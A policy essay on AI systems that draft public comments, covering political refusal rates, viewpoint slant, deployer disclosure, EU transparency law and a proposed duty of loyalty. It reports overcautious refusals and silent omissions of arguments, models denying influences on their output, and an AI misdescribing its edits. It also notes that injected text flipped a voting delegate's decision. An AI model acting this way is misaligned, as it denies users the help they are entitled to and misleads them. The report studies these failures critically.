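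Under Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026, a model in the company's MAI family must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). The code ranks above the policies of operators (called deployers in this report), which rank above users' preferences. Models must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of their actions.

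That protects an auditor better than it protects the resident. An auditor who reads the record a month later could discover that the model dropped an argument, but the hearing would be over. A model could also refuse a task without telling the user, who might then suspect a technical fault. Hennis advises companies to warn their service desks that a model that won't finish a job may be working as designed. Another clause would help the resident more. It requires models with access to a computer system to alert people before carrying out operations with lasting effects, and filing a statement in a public record is arguably one.

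Microsoft doesn't yet use the draft in training. It plans a revised version for around the end of 2026, to guide models from 2027. The code covers Microsoft's own models but not the others the company hosts, so a resident using a Microsoft product might have to ask which model declined their request.

### Whose requests models refuse

Models refuse many requests they could safely accept. For *OR-Bench*, Justin Cui and colleagues (2025) built 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and tested models from eight families. Models that rejected more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Some models did better than this trend, so the tradeoff isn't fixed. But a developer that makes its model more cautious about hateful text should expect it to refuse some legitimate speakers too.

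AI models refuse political requests at very different rates. SpeechMap, a public project by a pseudonymous developer, sorts replies to contentious prompts into full answers, evasions and refusals. In April 2025, xAI's Grok 3 fully answered 96 percent of the prompts, compared with an average of 71 percent across models.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is closer to the resident's case because it used pairs of requests from opposite political sides. Across 1,350 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent and Meta's Llama 4 refused 9 percent, while Grok 4 almost never refused. Developers have since replaced most of these models. Anthropic was also testing its own products and used a Claude model as the main grader.

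An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether refusals are fair. A rate of 3 percent could mean that a model refuses 3 percent of requests on each side, or 6 percent on one side and none on the other. Fairness depends on how often the model refuses only one of two opposing requests, and which one it refuses. If it refuses only the restrictive request in 40 pairs and only the permissive one in 10, it has a clear slant even if it accepts both requests in the other 1,300.

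A model can treat two sides unequally without refusing either, for example by writing three paragraphs for one and a list of caveats for the other. Anthropic also graded whether the two replies in a pair were equally detailed and helpful. GPT-5 passed in 89 percent of pairs, and the two Claude models passed in 94 and 95 percent. Llama 4 passed in only 66 percent, and it failed far more often than its refusals could explain.

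In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Sander Noels and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in six languages. They measured both hard censorship, meaning refusals and stock denials, and soft censorship, meaning the omission or downplaying of important facts. Models typically showed one kind or the other but rarely both. A company that reduces refusals to look less restrictive could therefore end up with more quiet omissions, which would be worse for the resident.

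We also can't assume which side a slant favors. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI counted unjustified political refusals as one of five forms of bias. Across all five, strongly worded liberal prompts made its models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. The weaker texts against immigration in Chalkidis's study point the other way, but they weren't refusals. The evidence shows that models treat some viewpoints unequally, but it doesn't establish that current models in general refuse one side more often.

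### When every provider refuses the same view

If one AI refuses to write a resident's statement but another will write it, the resident loses a few minutes. If four providers each independently refuse a given view with probability 0.2, the chance that all four refuse is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. If they all follow the same reasoning and refuse together, the chance is 0.2, or 1 in 5. Each provider's refusal rate is the same in both cases, so testing one model at a time can't reveal whether they refuse together.

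Providers may refuse the same requests because they train on much of the same text and fear the same scandals. *IssueBench*, by Paul Röttger and colleagues (2025), found that models from different companies had very similar slants when helping people write about political issues. Governments can also impose the same restrictions on several providers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent.

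OpenAI relies partly on competition to prevent excessive restrictions. Its 2025 Spec gave deployers broad latitude on the assumption that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". This works when the restriction comes from one app, but not when it comes from a model that many apps share or a policy that all the leading developers have adopted. People with technical skill could run an open-weight model themselves, but most residents preparing for a hearing won't.

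Those residents could still write their own statements, as everyone did until recently, but they would be at a disadvantage because their opponents would have help from a capable AI. The council might mistake poor writing for a poor case against the resolution. OpenAI prohibits using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and a shared refusal to argue one side of a public question could have that effect without anyone intending it.

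Providers should all refuse some requests, such as writing threats against the family. If three decline and the fourth agrees, the family is hardly safer, so each refusal is worth more when the others refuse too. When a resident wants help stating an opinion, a refusal does more harm if the others have also refused, because only the last willing provider keeps the resident from being excluded. The fewer the alternatives, the more closely a provider should follow the barrister's rule rather than the doctor's, which depends on having someone to refer the resident to.

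If a city's website accepts comments only through a built-in AI, a resident whom the AI refuses to help is shut out of the official record, even if other AI providers exist elsewhere. In the United States, a tool that helped only one side might also violate the First Amendment, which generally forbids governments to discriminate between viewpoints. The simplest safeguard is a box on the same page where people can submit their own words.

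## What deployers should disclose about value conflicts

Residents have little reason to type their own words into that box unless they know that the built-in AI tends to weaken their side. They can't easily learn this from the one draft they see, because a tendency only shows up across many. The deployer can run as many drafts as it likes to check for one. Its disclosures should then depend on who needs to know and what they can still do about it.

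Before deciding whether to use the app, choose another service or write the statement alone, the resident needs to know which model the app runs on, how its drafts for opposing sides compare, what standing instructions the deployer has given it, and what it will refuse to write. Once the AI is drafting, the resident needs details about their own statement, such as a figure the AI corrected, an argument it left out or a likely question that the notes don't answer. Listing every word choice would bury these details, so a workable rule is to flag any change that would alter what the council thinks the resident believes.

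The council should know that an AI is speaking, which resident it speaks for, whether the resident approved the words, and what the AI has authority to agree to. The council is not entitled to the resident's private notes or fallback positions. I also doubt that the AI should disclose its model's leanings when it addresses the council, because the council would then have to guess how much stronger the resident's real view was.

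Figures on the lean would be more useful to a council that receives hundreds of statements. If a model writes a share f of the statements and its drafts lean by b on average, the average of all the statements shifts by f × b. For example, if the model writes 60 percent of them and leans by half a point, the average shifts by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The council could calculate this if the deployer published b and each statement named the model that wrote it.

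### Why the AI's own account is not enough

Having the AI report its own bias would be the easiest form of disclosure, but it may be unreliable. Betley and colleagues detected influences on models by comparing paired requests, and the models often omitted or denied those influences. Even a perfectly honest model would have difficulty, because a bias is a pattern across many drafts. Suppose a model picks the milder of two equally good words in 60 percent of its statements against immigration and 40 percent of its statements for it. No single choice is wrong, so the model could check one draft carefully and find nothing to report.

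The deployer therefore has to measure the lean by giving the finished app paired requests for opposing sides and having readers from both sides grade how strongly each text argues for the requested side. The table shows what the deployer might publish, with invented grades from 0 (no support for the requested side) to 2 (full support).

| Proposal | Requests to argue for it | Requests to argue against it | Gap |
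|---|---|---|---|
| Admit more immigrants | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Allow taller apartment buildings | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Raise the property tax | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The average gap is zero, so a deployer that published only the average would look even-handed. It should publish both grades as well as the gap, because it could close the gap on immigration by weakening the stronger statements to a grade of 1.1, which would not help the resident.

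The deployer should also keep the request the same and change only what the AI knows about the user, such as party or income. A total can hide differences between groups, as it would have when trustee prompts moved Republicans' votes much further than Democrats' votes.

Small tests can mislead. If the grades of individual drafts have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error for a gap based on n drafts per side is about

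1.96 × 0.6 × √(2/n)

With 20 drafts per side, the margin is 0.37, too wide to tell the property tax gap from no gap. With 200, it is 0.12. The deployer also needs to date the results and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

### Scores against a published rulebook

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models and figures on how well the models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 specific points in the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. The older GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

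Publishing the rules and the scores together lets outsiders see where a model falls short of what the company promised. But the scores are coarse, because each point is tested with fewer than three conversations, most of them simple everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The published scores also predate the October 2026 version of the Spec.

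These scores would not reveal the resident's problem, because the grader sees one reply at a time. A mild statement against the resolution and a forceful one for it could both pass. A high score can also reflect obedience to someone other than the resident. In one test, a deployer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, a user asks for three to choose from, and the compliant reply is still a single haiku. A model that secretly kept statements moderate on a deployer's orders could score just as well, so the resident needs to know those orders too.

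### The deployer's instructions

Investment companies have begun to face this question. Many used to rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote clients' shares. Two of these, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced both with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, calls this the first such move by a major asset manager. Private Banker International reports that Proxy IQ produces recommendations for portfolio managers, so it doesn't replace human judgment entirely.

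In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes a personal delegate he built, the first of two small experimental systems. It used a written summary of his views on how companies should be run. The delegate recommended voting against a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems, and Hall recognized the reasoning as his own. He also found that text added to a proposal could flip the delegate's vote.

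The second system imitated ISS. Hall turned ISS's principles into instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, gave it 35 real shareholder proposals and compared its recommendations with those of ISS. With the right instructions, the two agreed on more than 90 percent of the proposals. But small changes in wording, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the agreement rate. With only 35 proposals, each changed recommendation moves that rate by almost three points, so some of the shifts could be due to chance.

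Hall's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size of the shifts. JPMorgan can't remove ideology from its votes by handing the analysis to an AI, because someone has to decide which principles the AI follows. An investor who trusts Proxy IQ because it has no agenda of its own still relies on the people who wrote its instructions.

The same is true of an app for public comments. Suppose its deployer tells the model to write "a persuasive, respectful statement that acknowledges other views". Few people would object to this instruction, but its last four words could lead the AI to concede that immigration has helped the city. The deployer may have chosen those words only because they sounded polite. It should publish any instruction that affects what the AI argues, and run its paired requests with and without that instruction to see how the output changes.

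Hall proposes that companies warn users when a small change in wording would reverse a recommendation, and that they offer models with different ideologies instead of one supposedly neutral model. The deployer would then need to publish test results for each model.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these disclosures under Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Lawmakers postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and some to August 2028, but according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, they left Article 50 largely unchanged.

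The Act uses "provider" for a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which includes most of the companies called deployers here. In the Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, other than for purely personal purposes. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI agent must also disclose the person it acts for. A notice only in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a general statement that a website uses AI.

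If the hearing took place in the EU, the AI would therefore have to tell the council that it is an AI and that it speaks for the resident. If the resident read the AI's draft aloud instead, nobody would have to tell the council anything. The AI would not be interacting with the council directly, and the duty to label AI-written text doesn't cover purely personal use.

An advocacy group that published AI-written articles about the resolution would have to label them, unless a qualified person had reviewed their substance, not just their spelling, and someone took editorial responsibility.

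Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images and sound that their systems generate. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply for systems on the market before August. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

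A company could follow all of these rules and still give one side of a debate weaker statements. The rules help the audience recognize AI, but they don't require anyone to tell the resident about the model's lean, the deployer's instructions or an argument the AI dropped. EU consumer law might fill part of this gap, because it prohibits misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a service. Someone could argue that a strong lean is one of those characteristics in a paid writing service. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, don't discuss that argument.

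### A duty of loyalty for companies

The US Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI agents. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found no requirement or standard mechanism for companies to disclose conflicts of interest in the agents they offer. One of their examples is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy products from other stores. Users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether Amazon's profits and advertising deals affect its recommendations.

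Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is useful but can't solve the problem alone. It works only for people with the time and skill to evaluate it, and with somewhere else to go. Users of an agent may also never see the options it rejected. They therefore want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, which would make them act in the user's best interests within the task the user has delegated. The duty would include at least four obligations:

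- disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- don't steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

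The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. US agency law provides a model for this duty, but courts are unlikely to apply that law to these companies automatically, so Congress or a regulator would have to impose it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would have companies register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense.

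The proposal addresses commercial conflicts much better than conflicts over values. If training data gives a model a slant on immigration, the company may earn nothing from it, and none of the four obligations fits it well. The general duty to serve the user's best interests might cover it. But a company could then defend softening a resident's statement by arguing, as a trustee would, that moderate speakers persuade more council members. For political speech, the law would protect residents better if it judged loyalty by the aims they stated.

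The duty would still require more than disclosure. A company that knew its app wrote weaker statements for one side would have to fix the problem or stop offering the service on that topic, not just add a warning.

Enforcement would be difficult. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see most breaches and usually lose little money from each one. The harm from a weak statement made on a user's behalf is even harder to value than the extra cost of an overpriced hotel. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including major and harmful departures from a user's instructions. But a company can only report what it has noticed. Published results from paired tests would give regulators and journalists something to check.

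An agent often uses its user's own login, so the other side can't tell the two apart. In the brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose digital credentials that would let the other side verify who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorized it to do. At the hearing, these credentials could show that the AI may answer questions but may not accept an amendment. Council members would then know not to treat a careless answer as the resident's consent.

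### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who got a better look at it. Some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were high. These advisers exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed this conflict than when it stayed secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

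Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the other person to discount their advice, and they may feel free to exaggerate because they think that person has had fair warning.

Disclosure helps only if it increases the listener's correction for bias by more than it increases the bias itself. Suppose that without disclosure, the advice is biased by 10 units and the listener corrects for 2, leaving an error of 8. If disclosure raises the correction to 5 but also raises the bias to 14, the error grows to 9, even though the listener is more skeptical.

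Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers' advice more biased, but it doesn't always. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found this effect again, and the behavioral scientist Sunita Sah later replicated it. Neither study found much evidence that disclosure changed how people used the advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased when they thought the norm was to look after themselves.

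A language model earns no commission, so there is little reason to expect it to exaggerate strategically. But it learned from human writing, so telling it that users will see a notice about its lean could still change its drafts. The deployer can test this by running the paired requests with and without the notice in the model's instructions. The company's staff are more likely than the model to react as the advisers did, and may see less need to reduce a lean once they have warned users about it.

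*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation, which includes the 2005 study of the same name, sets out three conditions for disclosure to work. People must be able to estimate how far the conflict has affected the advice, they must be able to correct for it, and the disclosure must not do new harm that they leave uncorrected. A warning that "AI may be biased" does not meet the first condition. A resident who sees a published gap of 0.7 points on immigration at least knows the direction and approximate size of the problem.

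Correcting for a model's lean is hard, even after a warning. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses, although they were obviously irrelevant. Similarly, a resident who reads a mild draft and is then warned that it is mild may make it only slightly stronger. Giving the warning first, or showing the resident a second draft from a model that leans the other way, would probably help more.

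### Explaining a disagreement

Legislators often have to explain votes that went against their constituents' wishes, and their explanations can mislead people even when every fact is correct. For *Explaining Explanations*, Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) sent all 100 US senators two letters from constituents, one for immigration reform and one against it. Senators were as likely to reveal their vote to constituents who disagreed with it as to those who agreed. But senators who had voted for the reform were more likely to mention their support for border security when writing to someone who opposed it. Senators who had voted against the reform told its supporters about their efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers.

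In a second experiment, ordinary people read examples of these replies. They were more likely to support a legislator who tailored the explanation than one who only described the vote. They also often misreported how the legislator had voted, even though they had read it in the letter.

An AI could do the same to the resident. It might write, "I kept your strong opening about community and added a vivid example, and I shortened the section on wages." If it shortened that section by removing the main argument, the resident may wrongly believe that the statement still makes their full case. A model trained to please its users may be especially likely to write explanations like this. The notice should therefore start with what the AI removed or changed and not surround it with compliments.

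Explanations are less effective when someone challenges them. In three survey experiments, *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* found that politicians' explanations stopped working when another source suggested a hidden motive, even a partisan source with little credibility. Politicians have opponents who will do this, but a resident reading a draft alone has no one to challenge the AI's explanation. An independent auditor could partly fill this role, as could a second AI that compares the draft with the notes and lists what is missing. The second AI should come from a different developer, so it is less likely to share the first one's lean.

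Telling people about a disagreement can also change their minds. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) describes studies in which eight Democratic state legislators sent constituents letters on issues such as the minimum wage and driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants, taking positions the constituents had not previously shared. In the first study, with one legislator, people assigned to receive a letter were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with its position a week later than people who received nothing.

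The second study, with the other seven legislators, compared letters that barely justified the position with letters that argued for it at length. The short letters moved constituents' opinions toward the legislator's position by about 4 percent of the scale, and there was no sign that the long ones did better. Constituents who had disagreed with the position did not think less of the legislator for taking it.

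A notice that a model "supports more immigration" might move the resident toward that view without giving any reason for it. People may defer less to an app than to a legislator they know, or they may defer more if they think the AI is neutral or better informed. To be safe, the notice should describe what happens to the drafts and leave out what the model favors. The finding about approval suggests that disclosure may not drive many users away. If so, a company has less reason to fear publishing its gaps and less incentive to close them.

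### Notices for the hearing

Many apps could satisfy a vague duty to disclose with a sentence like this:

> AI can make mistakes and may reflect bias. Please check important information.

It warns the resident to check the figures, which might catch the wrong claim about the foreign-born population. It does nothing about a weak argument, because the resident doesn't know which way the bias runs or what a stronger draft would look like. A better notice would appear before the resident starts, using the invented grades from earlier:

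> This app uses [name and version of the model]. In our November tests, its statements against admitting more immigrants were weaker (1.1 out of 2) than its statements in favor (1.8). We instruct it to acknowledge other views. You can turn off this instruction, choose another model or write your own statement.

This notice tells the resident the direction and size of the gap and offers ways around it. It doesn't improve the model. Its figures are also averages, so this resident's draft could be stronger or weaker than they suggest. Weekly users will stop reading the notice, so it should appear only for topics with a substantial gap.

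The next notice would come with the draft, ideally the night before the hearing:

> The draft differs from your notes in two ways. It doesn't say that the foreign-born population doubled, because city records show that it rose by 10 percent in five years. It also leaves out the accusation against your neighbors, because your notes contain no evidence for it. Your notes don't say whether you would accept an exception for nurses. What should the council hear if someone asks?

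The resident can now check the records, reconsider the accusation and settle the question about nurses while there is still time. But the notice covers only changes the AI has identified. The AI should not add that the rest of the draft is faithful, because it can't establish that from a single draft. To check the rest, the resident would have to rely on the published tests or compare the draft with one from another model.

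At the hearing, the AI would begin with a notice for the council:

> This is an AI system speaking for [name], who read and approved this statement. The system can use [name]'s notes to answer questions but has no authority to accept amendments.

This disclosure would meet the Commission's standard for AI agents and make it harder for a council member to present an improvised answer as a concession. The deployer would have to ensure the app includes the words "read and approved" only when the resident has opened the final text and confirmed it. Even then, the council would not know whether the resident had wanted a stronger statement and settled for this one.
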